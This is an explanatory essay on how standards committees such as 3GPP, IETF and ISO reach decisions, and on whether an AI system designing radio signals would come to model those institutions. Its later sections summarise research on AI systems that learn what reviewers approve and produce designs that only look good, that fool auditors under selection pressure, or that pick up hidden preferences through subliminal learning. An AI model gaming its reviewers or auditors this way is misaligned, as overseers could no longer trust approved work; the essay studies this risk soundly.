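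ETSI's national votes can produce equally odd results. The EU and EFTA countries together have 343 votes on a European Standard. If all of them vote and only France, Germany and Italy oppose a draft, it passes with 74.6 per cent. If the Netherlands, with 13 votes, also opposes it, support drops to 70.8 per cent and the draft fails, but if Belgium, with 12, does so instead, the draft passes with 71.1 per cent.

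In 3GPP, two corporate groups with 16 votes each can together block any proposal if no more than 110 votes are cast. To pass their own proposal in a ballot of 110, they would need 47 more votes. Keeping a rival's pilot pattern out of the specification is therefore much easier than getting one's own in.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but in real committees they aren't. If C always votes with A because A is its biggest customer, the coalition of A, B and D never forms, and D has no power. To predict a vote, a delegate has to know about such relationships, which don't appear in the voting rules or technical documents.

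### Recruiting voters

Where people gain a vote by attending or joining, a company can try to pack the meeting with its supporters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered an unusually blatant attempt. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, tubing that protects electric wires. One of the association's expert panels had agreed to add plastic conduit to the code, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

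Makers of steel conduit, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit proposal. The recruits included sales agents, employees who had nothing to do with electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on the campaign and directed their voters by walkie-talkie and hand signals. Members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

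The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them. A jury nevertheless awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples. Allied Tube argued that it was immune because it was trying to influence legislation. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven to two, eight years after the association's vote. It held that companies with an economic interest don't have that immunity when they use decision-making power in a private association to set a standard. Steel makers could still argue before the association that plastic conduit was a fire risk. Indian Head's design had passed the technical review but lost because of who turned up to vote.

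IEEE dealt with a similar suspicion in its 802.20 working group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Qualcomm backed one of the leading proposals. Intel and Motorola appealed, claiming they hadn't had enough time to prepare alternatives, and there were complaints that the chair favoured Qualcomm. On 8 June 2006 the Standards Board suspended all the group's work until 1 October, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance. It then reorganised the group under new leadership. In July 2007 IEEE replaced individual voting in the group with one vote per entity, which removed the advantage of sending many engineers.

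IEEE approved the 802.20 standard in June 2008, but it never came into wide use. The suspension shows that a majority in the group was not enough, because a higher board could question how the group had reached its decision. It doesn't prove that the favoured design was technically worse.

The ISO vote on Office Open XML shows how companies can recruit support one country at a time. Microsoft had developed the file format for its Office programs. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted the text, which was more than 6,000 pages long, to ISO and IEC through a fast-track procedure. ISO had already published a rival format, OpenDocument, and governments were beginning to ask for standardised formats when they bought software.

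In Sweden, more than twenty companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in return for taking part, an offer the company later called a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled its vote because one participant had voted more than once. Several other countries became participating members of the responsible committee shortly before the ballot, so their votes counted towards the two-thirds majority.

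The first ballot closed in September 2007. Of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no, 17 were in favour, five short of the 22 required. Overall, 18 of the 69 votes were negative, one more than the limit. At a five-day meeting in Geneva the following February, delegates considered about 1,000 proposed responses to the countries' comments and voted on most of them without discussing them individually. Countries could then change their votes. This time 24 of 32 participating members approved, and only 10 of 71 votes overall were negative, so the standard passed. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals and published the standard in November 2008.

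Microsoft's critics attributed the result to lobbying, while its supporters pointed out that the text had improved between the ballots. Both probably played a part, and the vote totals don't show how much each mattered. Seven more yes votes among participating members were enough to change the outcome, and winning them required people who knew how each country's committee worked.

### Decisions without a vote

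3GPP seldom votes on technical questions. Its groups must first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides whether to hold a vote. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists well over a hundred elections between March 2021 and May 2025, but only 17 votes on technical questions or disputed agreements. None of the 17 is clearly from a radio group, the kind of group that would decide on the pilot pattern, although one entry doesn't name its group.

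Voting rules still affect decisions that never reach a ballot. If members with 30 of 100 votes oppose a design, its supporters can work out that it would fail, so they have a reason to compromise. A small company with a good technical objection may also get a change, because the group has to take its view into account. But only opposition from an important part of the interests concerned prevents consensus, so the chair may treat a lone university's objection differently from the same objection raised by three network operators.

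The IETF avoids formal votes in its working groups. It has no members, anyone can join a mailing list and send in a draft, and participants speak as individuals. A chair may ask participants to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support. Nottingham's talk at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, describes consensus as declared by chairs without a count. After a working group agrees, the wider IETF can still object in a last call.

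In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), Pete Resnick argued that a group might have rough consensus with five people in favour and a hundred against, if the hundred had been recruited to repeat an objection that the group had already considered and answered. The steel companies' 230 voters would, in theory, have counted for little under such a rule. But the rule depends heavily on whether the chair can recognise a good argument and is willing to overrule a crowd.

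### What chairs, rapporteurs and editors control

A 3GPP chair sends out the draft agenda, which includes the deadline for documents, at least 21 days before a meeting. If a group must choose between designs X and Y by voting, the chair puts them to the vote one at a time and chooses the order. If 72 of 100 voters would accept X and 80 would accept Y, because many are happy with either, then whichever design the chair puts first passes and the group never votes on the other.

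The chair can also move a group forward despite opposition by declaring a "working agreement". 3GPP intends this for cases in which a clear majority supports an approach and a small minority keeps opposing it. Work continues on the majority's approach unless a member challenges the agreement at least seven days before the meeting at which the group could vote on it. If challenged, the agreement needs 71 per cent of the vote to stand. Suppose 75 voters support the pilot pattern and 25 oppose it. As long as the group waits for consensus, the 25 may be able to hold it up indefinitely. Once the chair declares a working agreement, the opponents have to find at least five more votes or accept the majority's approach.

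Electing a chair can take fewer votes than adopting a technique. A candidate needs 71 per cent in the first ballot, but if there are only two candidates, the one with more votes wins the second. A coalition with 51 of 100 votes can't force its design into a specification, but it can choose the person who will judge whether there is consensus on it. However, chairs must be impartial, and they normally serve no more than two consecutive two-year terms. A member that considers a chair biased can have its objection recorded and take it to the Project Co-ordination Group, which oversees 3GPP, but the chair's ruling stands until that group overturns it.

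Rapporteurs and editors have less formal power, but they often work on the text that everyone else must try to change. The 71 per cent threshold makes approved text hard to change. Suppose 55 of 100 members prefer pattern X and 45 prefer Y. Neither side has enough votes to remove a pattern that is already in the approved specification, so if Y is there, it stays even though the majority prefers X. An editor who writes the first draft may influence the result by choosing the starting point, although the group still has to approve the text. Editors also turn loosely worded decisions into exact requirements, and other delegates may not check every sentence. With the group's agreement, a 3GPP rapporteur can chair a meeting on a particular topic, but that meeting can't vote, and the parent group normally has to ratify its decisions.

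Officers can also influence what a finished standard means. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that many states and cities have made law. In 1971 a small firm called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's device cut off the fuel after a short delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the part of the code covering such devices.

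He and the subcommittee's chair helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chair, who wrote the answer without consulting the full subcommittee. The answer implied that such a device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers. ASME later told Hydrolevel that the code did not forbid time delays, but the firm never recovered and eventually sold its assets for scrap value.

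In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law because its officers had appeared to act with its authority. ASME was liable even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. McDonnell & Miller could damage its competitor without a patent, a better device or a vote because one ASME officer could help write the question and another could answer it.

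### What an AI system could hold

Once the pilot pattern is in the specification, the 71 per cent threshold protects it, even if the engineer never attends another meeting. But only 3GPP members can propose changes to a specification, and members must belong to one of the partner bodies. In a face-to-face meeting, people who join remotely can neither vote nor formally object. A member that can't send anyone may ask another member to present its views or, in exceptional cases, ask the chair to introduce its documents, though the chair may refuse.

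The remaining advantages go to organisations and people. Full and associate members of ETSI must be legal persons, which an AI system is not. A candidate for chair in 3GPP needs a letter of support from the member they represent. A chair who changes employer needs a new letter, and one who moves to another company must also either get the group's consent to stay in office or stand for election again. An AI system that designs radio signals could not meet these conditions, and a firm could not transfer its membership to the system.

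Because the IETF has no formal membership, it is the easiest of these bodies for an automated system to take part in. Nottingham reported that some apparently autonomous bots were already doing so, and he wants a human to send and defend every contribution. A system trained only on engineering could find a flaw in a rival's protocol, and if chairs judge objections by their technical quality, the objection would count no matter who posted it. But that training would not cover whether the group had already settled the question or whether the chair would agree to reopen it.

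A firm could also base its votes on a system's output. Suppose a corporate group with 16 votes in 3GPP always backs whichever pattern scores best in the system's simulator. The system's output would then determine all 16 votes, even though the system had no information about voting. But the system couldn't offer to support a competitor's proposal in return for help with its own, and a competitor that learned how the simulator scored designs could tailor its proposals to win those votes. The votes would still belong to the group's companies, and the firm could stop following the scores at the next meeting.

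## Whether technical merit is enough to get a proposal adopted

A researcher could test whether a good design succeeds on its merits by submitting it to a committee twice, once under a famous name and once under an unknown one. Standards bodies don't run such trials, but in the early 2000s overworked clerks at the IETF accidentally created something close to one.

### When the IETF hid its authors' names

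The IETF's staff announce each new proposal, called an Internet-Draft, by e-mail. When submissions piled up before meetings, the staff often shortened the author list to "et al.", although the draft's first page still showed every name. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name*, used this practice to measure how much an author's name helps a proposal. They studied drafts with two to five authors from 2000 to 2003, of which 3,719 came from individuals and 1,326 from working groups. They classed an author as high-status if that person had ever chaired a working group.

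Drafts written in a rush may be worse, so they might fail more often whoever wrote them. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore measured how much publication rates fell when the staff hid the names of authors who had never been chairs, and how much further they fell when the hidden name was a chair's. Their simplest model implies these rates for drafts from individuals:

| Announcement | Published, no chair among the authors | Published, a chair among the authors |
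|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Names hidden | 0.5% | 3.9% |

Having a chair among the authors adds 10 percentage points when the announcement shows the chair's name but only 3.4 when it doesn't, so the visible name accounts for about two-thirds of the chair's advantage. The version published in 2011, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

The likely reason is that nobody could read everything the IETF received, which was about 80 new or revised documents a week, or some 1,800 pages. Drafts with a chair's name visible came up on more mailing lists. Discussion also gives authors corrections, so attention may improve a draft as well as make it better known.

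Hiding authors' names made no difference to drafts from working groups, 47 per cent of which reached publication. The groups had often commissioned these drafts, so people would have read them whoever wrote them. But a newcomer's draft seldom starts in a working group, and the result doesn't show whether names help authors get commissions.

The estimate for individuals depends on few cases, because the staff hid a chair's name on only 127 drafts. At a publication rate of 3.9 per cent, about five of those would be published, compared with about 13 if the chair's name had made no difference, so the main finding depends on a difference of about eight drafts. When Simcoe and Waguespack also took account of each author's earlier publications, hiding a chair's name no longer had a separate effect, but hiding the name of a much-published author did, so readers may have been responding to a record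 of good work.

Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that readers can learn something about a proposal's quality from the names on it, which would make it reasonable to pay attention to them. Later patents cited chairs' published documents about as often as other people's. If chairs had been held to a lower standard, their documents should have been less useful and cited less often. An excellent first proposal is still at a disadvantage, because nothing in its announcement distinguishes it from the mediocre ones.

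### Good patents and active owners

In mobile standards, firms rather than individuals make the proposals, and patents provide a record of them. In *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) compared 752 US patents that their owners had declared essential to W-CDMA, the main 3G standard, with 9,562 randomly chosen patents from the same technical fields and years. They measured a patent's merit by how often later patents cited it, adjusted for its age. They measured its owner's involvement by either the number of 3GPP work items the owner supported or its voting weight in ETSI.

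Both merit and involvement mattered. On average, the declared patents had about two and a half times as many citations as the comparison patents. In the model with the most controls, a patent one standard deviation higher in citations had 34 per cent better odds of being on the essential list. The odds were 76 per cent better if the patent's owner was one standard deviation more active, which means supporting about 11 more work items. When the researchers measured involvement by votes instead of work items, the figures were 32 per cent for citations and 69 per cent for involvement.

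Bekkers and colleagues concluded that involvement was a stronger factor than technical merit. The comparison is less decisive than it looks because they measured merit by citations, and such a rough measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. Supporting many work items may also be a sign of good engineers, as the researchers acknowledge. Voting weight avoids that problem, but it depends on a company's turnover, so it partly measures company size.

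Another weakness is that the study explains patent declarations rather than the adoption of proposals. A company with people in every meeting knows the standard's text better and can declare more patents against it, even if its techniques were no more likely to be accepted. Experts had judged only about a fifth of the declared 3G patent families essential, so much of what the study explains may be companies' willingness to declare patents.

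In the study by Bekkers and colleagues, Qualcomm owned 208 of the 752 patents. These had more than three times the citations of an average patent of their age, and one, on generating signals for the CDMA radio technique, had the most in the sample. Qualcomm wasn't active in ETSI when Europe chose its 3G technology, but the main candidates all relied on techniques it had patented. Bekkers and colleagues therefore attribute its position to technical value. When they excluded Qualcomm's patents, merit mattered less and involvement mattered more.

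So a design can get into a standard even if its owner is largely absent from the committee. But an American standard had used Qualcomm's CDMA patents since 1993, and by the time Europe decided, engineers could study working networks instead of relying on simulations from a company they didn't know.

### Allies and hired contacts

The firm with the pilot pattern is more likely to find three supporters for its work item if it already works with other members elsewhere. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied 3GPP firms' membership of industry consortia over several years. In these private groups, companies discuss a technology before or alongside formal standardisation. Firms that took part in consortia contributed more to new specifications, and those that had met other 3GPP members there also found it easier to make change requests to existing specifications.

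Active firms may join everything, which would produce the same pattern even if consortia had no effect. Leiponen addressed this by using two outside events that changed firms' connections, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms in 3GPP, which makes a causal reading more plausible. An earlier version of Leiponen's study also describes how firms that have become central in the committees gain more influence through change requests.

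Bar and Leiponen (2014) found that firms' ties to one another also influenced which of the small drafting committees they supported. Firms were more likely to support a committee started by a company whose technology differed from their own, perhaps because they had more to learn there. An outsider with an unusual speciality might benefit from this, provided other firms know about the outsider.

Engineers can take their contacts with them when they change employer. Dokko and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Social Capital for Hire*, traced 301 job moves among 186 firms in the American committees for mobile-phone standards, mostly during the 1990s. They scored engineers and firms by how often each had sat in meetings with others. They asked whether hiring well-connected people gave a firm more influence, measured by the intellectual property rights it claimed in the standards and by how many documents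 its staff edited.

Hiring did help firms with property rights. The estimates imply that raising the score of a firm's new hires by one standard deviation increased its claims by roughly half, though the average was only 0.16 claims a year. The effect faded once the calculation included the firm's own score, which suggests that the hires helped by making the firm better connected. The benefit was also smaller when the firm already had several people in the same meetings.

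The number of patents the new hires had made no detectable difference. The estimate is too imprecise to show that contacts matter and inventiveness doesn't, and the firms' own patents were associated with more influence. A firm might also hire a veteran as part of a planned campaign in the committee, in which case the campaign rather than the veteran could explain the later claims.

Dokko and Rosenkopf describe how delegates trade support in deals outside the meeting room. One delegate often heard others explain a position as "just what the company that pays my salary tells me to do". That remark suggests that engineers can agree in private on which design is better and still oppose it in the meeting. It also helps explain why personal trust might survive a change of employer.

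None of these studies of firms rated the technical merit of the rival proposals. They show that connected firms get more of their work into standards, but those firms may also write better proposals because their engineers hear early what other companies need.

### The trouble with counting contributions

Newer data make it easier to see what happens inside 3GPP. Baron and Gupta's *Unpacking 3GPP standards* describes a database of membership, attendance, chairmanships, work items, contributions and votes, covering the 3G and 4G standards. A researcher could use it to check whether a firm's proposals did better after one of its staff became chair. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, which has an interest in how people measure leadership in mobile technology.

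Qualcomm (2022) itself calls counting contributions a flawed way to rank companies. It argues that 3GPP groups gradually accept and refine concepts instead of accepting or rejecting each member's document. A group often just "notes" a document, even if it later accepts the idea in it. The idea then moves forward in another document that records what several companies have agreed. Late change requests mostly tidy up the text.

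The objection is self-interested but sound. Suppose the firm with the pilot pattern submits one document, which the group marks as noted rather than agreed before adopting the pattern in a joint text. A rival submits ten wording corrections, and the group agrees to them all. A simple count of agreed documents gives the firm a success rate of zero and the rival 100 per cent, although every phone will use the firm's pattern.

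The number of documents makes careful reading difficult. *How the work moves, and how to follow it*, a chapter of an online guide to 3GPP, counts 4,235 documents in a single working group, CT1, in the twelve months to 4 August 2026. Of these, 2,835 were change requests and another 563 proposed changes to texts still in draft. A researcher who wants to know whether the better idea won has to trace it through documents like these, and needs a measure of technical merit that doesn't depend on the committee's choice.

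### Two codes for 5G

3GPP's choice of error-correcting codes for 5G is a good place to look for such a measure, because engineers could compare the candidates in simulation. These codes add extra bits to a message so the receiver can repair errors. 3G and 4G phones used turbo codes for data. For 5G, companies also proposed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented at MIT around 1960, and polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Ankara published in 2009.

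No candidate code was best at everything. A code that corrects more errors may need a larger chip or more power, and performance varies with message length. In Lisbon in October 2016, the working group chose LDPC for long blocks of mobile-broadband data. In Reno that November, it extended LDPC to all mobile-broadband data and chose polar codes for all but very short control messages. Control messages carry instructions such as when a phone may transmit.

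This division makes technical sense. LDPC decoders can process many bits at once, which suits long blocks at high speed, while polar codes do well on short messages. A committee that wanted only to satisfy both camps could have assigned the codes the other way round, but that would have been harder to defend, so technical merit limited the bargains the committee could make.

Technical merit probably didn't fully decide the choice between polar codes and LDPC, which was close for short blocks of data. Huawei had spent years developing polar codes, Qualcomm was a leading supporter of LDPC, and the companies' positions largely followed their investments. In 2018, critics on Chinese social media accused Lenovo of disloyalty for having backed LDPC in Lisbon, and Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company.

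Arıkan's case is more encouraging for outsiders. He had proved that polar codes could approach the theoretical limit on reliable communication, but they performed poorly at practical code lengths. Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy then devised a better decoding method, and Huawei's engineers turned the research into contributions to 3GPP. A university professor's idea reached every 5G phone within about a decade because others with the necessary skills and committee seats had reason to take it up. He already had ties to the field, however, as he had written his doctorate at MIT under Gallager.

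### Ciphers and the trust they need

Committees have more reason to care who designed a cipher than who designed a pilot pattern. A rival can check a pilot pattern's claimed accuracy by rerunning the simulations, but tests of a cipher can only show that known attacks fail, and its designer might know an attack that others don't.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, published the ciphers Simon and Speck in 2013. They were fast and compact, which suited small devices with little memory. Outside researchers broke only weakened versions. The United States then tried to add them to an ISO/IEC standard for lightweight encryption.

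Delegates from several countries suspected that the NSA was promoting ciphers it knew how to break. The NSA withdrew the smaller versions and in 2017 published notes on its design choices, four years after it published the ciphers. This didn't satisfy the critics. Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer in the Belgian delegation, complained that the NSA's representatives had failed to answer technical questions properly. In April 2018 the committee cancelled the project.

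Distrust of the sponsor was a large part of the reason for the rejection, but the missing explanations were also a technical defect, because a cipher is harder to assess when its designers won't explain their design choices. Later in 2018, another ISO/IEC committee published standards that used the same ciphers, Simon and Speck, for radio-frequency identification tags. An author who is unwelcome in one committee may therefore do better in another, provided somebody knows that the other committee exists.

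Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, had recently given the delegates a reason for suspicion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had standardised it in 2006, on the NSA's advice. The method was slow, its output wasn't perfectly random, and it used two constants whose origin the standard didn't explain. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept a related secret that let them predict the output.

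They didn't prove that anyone had done so, and the method stayed in the standard for years. After press reports in 2013 based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and in 2015 it dropped it from the revised standard. Outside experts who reviewed the episode for NIST urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could depend less on the NSA.

The two cases suggest that a sponsor's reputation can outweigh the quality of the design, whether it helps or hurts the proposal. The NSA's reputation helped get a poor generator into a standard when NIST trusted the agency. After that trust was gone, the NSA's sponsorship helped keep out two ciphers that nobody had publicly broken.

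### Competitions with published tests

NIST had already chosen a cipher differently. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for its ageing encryption standard. Entrants had to publish complete specifications, explain their designs and agree to charge no royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 candidates, and the entrants and other experts then tried to break them.

In NIST's competition to choose a new encryption standard, a famous sponsor did little to protect a proposal. Deutsche Telekom presented a cipher called Magenta at the first conference in 1998, and cryptographers in the audience found a serious weakness before the event was over. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian researchers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists that included entries from IBM and RSA Laboratories, and published its reasons along with comparisons of speed and security.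 Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of today's internet traffic.

NIST still had to use judgement in choosing Rijndael over Serpent, another finalist. It considered Rijndael's safety margin adequate and Serpent's larger, but Rijndael was faster on many kinds of equipment. Someone who cared more about security margins could have chosen Serpent. Unlike with a closed committee, readers can see how NIST weighed safety margin against speed and can disagree with it.

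A published attack can also defeat a proposal after years of support. SIKE, a method whose designers included researchers at Amazon and Microsoft, advanced through several rounds of NIST's later competition for encryption that could resist quantum computers. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the University of Leuven broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone could repeat the attack, so SIKE failed despite its supporters' reputation.

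Explaining how constants were chosen helps in the same way. The widely used SHA-256 function, which produces a short fingerprint of a file, takes its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. Readers can recalculate them and see that the designer had little freedom to hide anything. The NSA also designed SHA-256, so a designer many people distrust can still win acceptance if others can check the choices.

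Open competitions, however, take a lot of time and expert work. NIST needed almost five years from announcing the AES contest to publishing the standard, and it relied on experts who attacked the candidates largely for free. No 3GPP group could do this for each of several thousand documents a year. Competitions suit a few components that many systems will share and that entrants can specify separately. A change to a pilot pattern, by contrast, has to fit the rest of the specification, and the people best able to judge the fit are often engineers at the proposer's competitors.

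### An unknown author with an excellent design

The IETF figures come closest to describing such an author's chances, but they probably overstate the chances of a complete newcomer. The 5.5 per cent publication rate covers drafts with no chair among the authors, and many of those authors had already published with the IETF. Of all individual drafts, 43 per cent had at least one such previously published author.

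Average publication rates also don't show how often the rare excellent draft is published. Suppose one in every 100 drafts from authors without a chair is excellent. If the IETF published all of those and 4.5 per cent of the rest, the overall rate would be about 5.5 per cent. The rate would be the same if the IETF couldn't recognise excellence and published 5.5 per cent of both kinds. The overall rate is therefore consistent with merit being nearly sufficient for publication and with merit making no difference.

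Records of adoption also leave out engineers who never submitted a design because no employer would pay for their travel or because their firm couldn't find three supporters. If these engineers often have good ideas, the records make committees look more open than they are. But the advantage of established firms may partly reflect sensible filtering if most of the missing ideas are poor. To find out which is true, researchers would need experts to score proposals, including those that never reached a committee, without knowing who wrote them.

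The strongest evidence that merit can be enough comes from cases where outsiders could check a result themselves, as with Castryck and Decru's attack or Qualcomm's working networks. A pilot pattern is fairly easy to check by simulation, so an unknown author has better prospects proposing one than proposing a cipher, although rival engineers still have to decide that the simulation is worth running.

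Delegates would usually know who had submitted a design produced by an AI system. If a large manufacturer submitted it, they would see the manufacturer's name, and its contacts could ask colleagues to read the document. If a small firm with no history in 3GPP submitted the same design, fewer people might look at it, even though the engineering would be just as good.

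## What it means for a system to model an institution

The small firm would have a better chance if its system produced designs that suited both the committee and the radio channel. A system might do so because it models what the members want, or only because its developers kept adjusting it until its designs passed. Some AI safety researchers hope to prevent such modeling by keeping information about people out of AI systems.

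### The case for systems without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons for caution about systems that model human preferences or behaviour. The main one concerns how people check a system's work. They often can't fully verify a complicated design, so they judge it partly by how good it looks. A design that looks good is probably good if the system has no information about its judges, but a system that has learned what they approve of may produce designs that only look good.

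Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Of every 100 designs, they approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. If the system learns the reviewers' tastes and they then approve 60 per cent of the bad designs, they approve 45 good designs and 30 bad ones, and only 60 per cent of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

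In standards work, the reviewers include rival engineers. If the system has learned what makes them approve a proposal, their approval of the pilot pattern is weaker evidence that the pattern works.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a software fault can do more damage in a system that holds accurate information about people, because manipulating people requires predicting their mistakes. But they accept that developers would struggle to make a system useful without such information. Even an apparently neutral task contains some information about the people who set it, and a task such as designing a city's transport network directly concerns people.

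In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it considered nothing else. Hubinger worried that such a system might design another system without that restriction. It could also produce powerful technology without helping anyone make other AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about people.

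Others object that avoiding human models makes human oversight harder. Scores based only on the result, such as accuracy in a simulator, contain little information about the engineers who give them. Engineers who also judge how the system reached the result may catch faults that the result doesn't show, but the system can learn much more about them from those judgements.

How practical the restriction is depends on how strictly developers apply it. One strict version would allow only training data that would be equally likely in a universe with different physics and different minds. Radio engineering can't meet that condition, because a useful pilot pattern has to fit the frequency bands governments have assigned and the phones people already own. A looser version would allow such facts but leave out companies and committees. This is more realistic for the pilot pattern, since a simulator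 can score the pattern without human judgement. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a specialised system can do valuable scientific work without a model of people.

A firm can't get the same protection by giving a general-purpose language model only radio problems, because limiting the model's tasks doesn't limit its knowledge. Such a model was trained on large parts of the internet, very probably including material about standards bodies.

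### Four kinds of knowledge

"Knowing about the committee" can mean several things, and they don't all give a system the same ability to manoeuvre.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical content | Accuracy falls when pilots are further apart | Choose a spacing |
| Written procedure | A contested proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast | Work out how many votes would block a design |
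| What particular members want | One manufacturer has millions of old phones that the new pattern would disrupt | Predict an objection |
| How to act on those wants | The manufacturer would accept the pattern as an optional feature | Offer the option in return for support |

Unlike technical content, the other three kinds can form part of an institutional model if the system uses them to choose its outputs. Procedure alone is of little use for bargaining, which also requires information about what members want and what they would accept in exchange.

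A designer, human or machine, might learn that committees more often accept backward-compatible designs, which older phones can also use. In a hypothetical case, pattern X raises data capacity by 6 per cent but does not work with older phones, while pattern Y works with them and raises capacity by 4 per cent. The committee has accepted 30 per cent of incompatible designs in the past and 60 per cent of compatible ones.

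A system that maximises capacity chooses X. If its simulator includes old phones and subtracts the errors they would make, it may choose Y instead. The system still has only technical knowledge, although the engineers who added old phones to the simulator may have been thinking of the committee.

A different system might multiply each gain by the chance of acceptance. X then scores 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and Y scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the system chooses Y. This system does model the institution, because it uses information about how the committee decides. But the model is very small. It reduces all the members' wishes to two percentages, without identifying who objects or why, and would not help in making a deal.

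A system with the third kind of knowledge could link the low acceptance of incompatible designs to the manufacturer with the old phones. A system with the fourth kind might submit X with Y as an option, expecting the manufacturer to withdraw its objection. But a system with any of the four kinds might submit Y, so nobody can tell from a single design which kind the system used.

### How institutional facts enter technical data

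A technical specification partly records what its committee was willing to accept. Optional features often exist because members could not agree on a single solution. 5G's use of one error-correcting code for data and another for control messages reflects both engineering and companies' earlier investments. 3GPP specifications normally end with a change history that lists the approved change requests and the meetings where they were approved. Each request lists the companies that submitted it.

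Even without the names and dates, the text would still reflect the committee's choices. Suppose members submit 100 backward-compatible designs and 100 incompatible ones, and the committee accepts 40 of the first and 10 of the second. Compatible designs are then half of the proposals but 80 per cent of the accepted designs. A system that learns to write text like the specification will tend to propose compatible designs about 80 per cent of the time, even if it has never seen a rejected proposal or a vote.

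Language models can also infer facts that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues further trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it. Other models, trained on individual coin tosses, could determine whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated structures.

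Researchers later found that data can carry information a reader would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed one model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the researchers had filtered out anything that visibly referred to owls. The effect depended on the two models having the same or closely matched starting points. A firm that trained its radio system on another model's designs could therefore transfer unintended tendencies to it, at least if the two systems were closely related.

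Neither experiment shows that a model can recover a committee's preferences from a radio specification. Those preferences change over time, and engineering reasons for a choice are hard to separate from political ones. The model that identified Paris had also learned a great deal about cities before the experiment. A system never trained on text about cities could perhaps have worked out the unnamed place's position relative to the others, but it could not have named it as Paris. Similarly, a system trained only on radio engineering might learn that something favours compatible designs without having any concept of a committee. Some researchers expect very capable systems to go further and work out from their tasks what sort of people set them. Others think a system could become far better than people at a narrow subject, such as proving theorems, without reasoning about anything outside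 it.

### What filtering the data can remove

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering a language model's training data can keep it from learning about a subject, in this case knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter used a list of suspicious terms to select documents, which a trained classifier then examined. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

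The filtered models did much worse on questions about the excluded subject, and the researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The gap also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

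*Deep Ignorance* provides good evidence that a developer can withhold a body of specialist knowledge, but institutional knowledge is harder to isolate. A filter could fairly easily remove minutes, voting rules and company names from a radio engineering collection, but removing the committee's preferences from the specifications would also remove the designs that reflect them. The paper's filter also targeted a subject that most other work doesn't need, whereas a radio engineering system with no information about old phones would produce worse designs.

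The result with prompts matters even more for daily use. An engineer who pastes in a rival's objections and asks for a revised pattern gives the system institutional facts, even if the developers filtered such facts out of its training data. A system trained only on radio data might not understand the rival's commercial reasons, but it could still change the pattern to meet a technical objection.

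### Selection without understanding

A system can come to produce designs that suit a committee even if it starts with no information about the committee. Suppose the firm runs ten versions of its design system with slightly different settings. Every version searches for designs with high accuracy per pilot. After each 3GPP meeting, the firm deletes the two versions whose designs fared worst and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the two whose designs did best. After enough meetings, the surviving versions will tend to produce designs that 3GPP accepts.

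Kumar and Garrabrant noticed that checking has the same problem. If developers reject a system whose designs fail an audit and build another, the process favours systems that pass, including those that fool the auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its auditors, because it acts less often.

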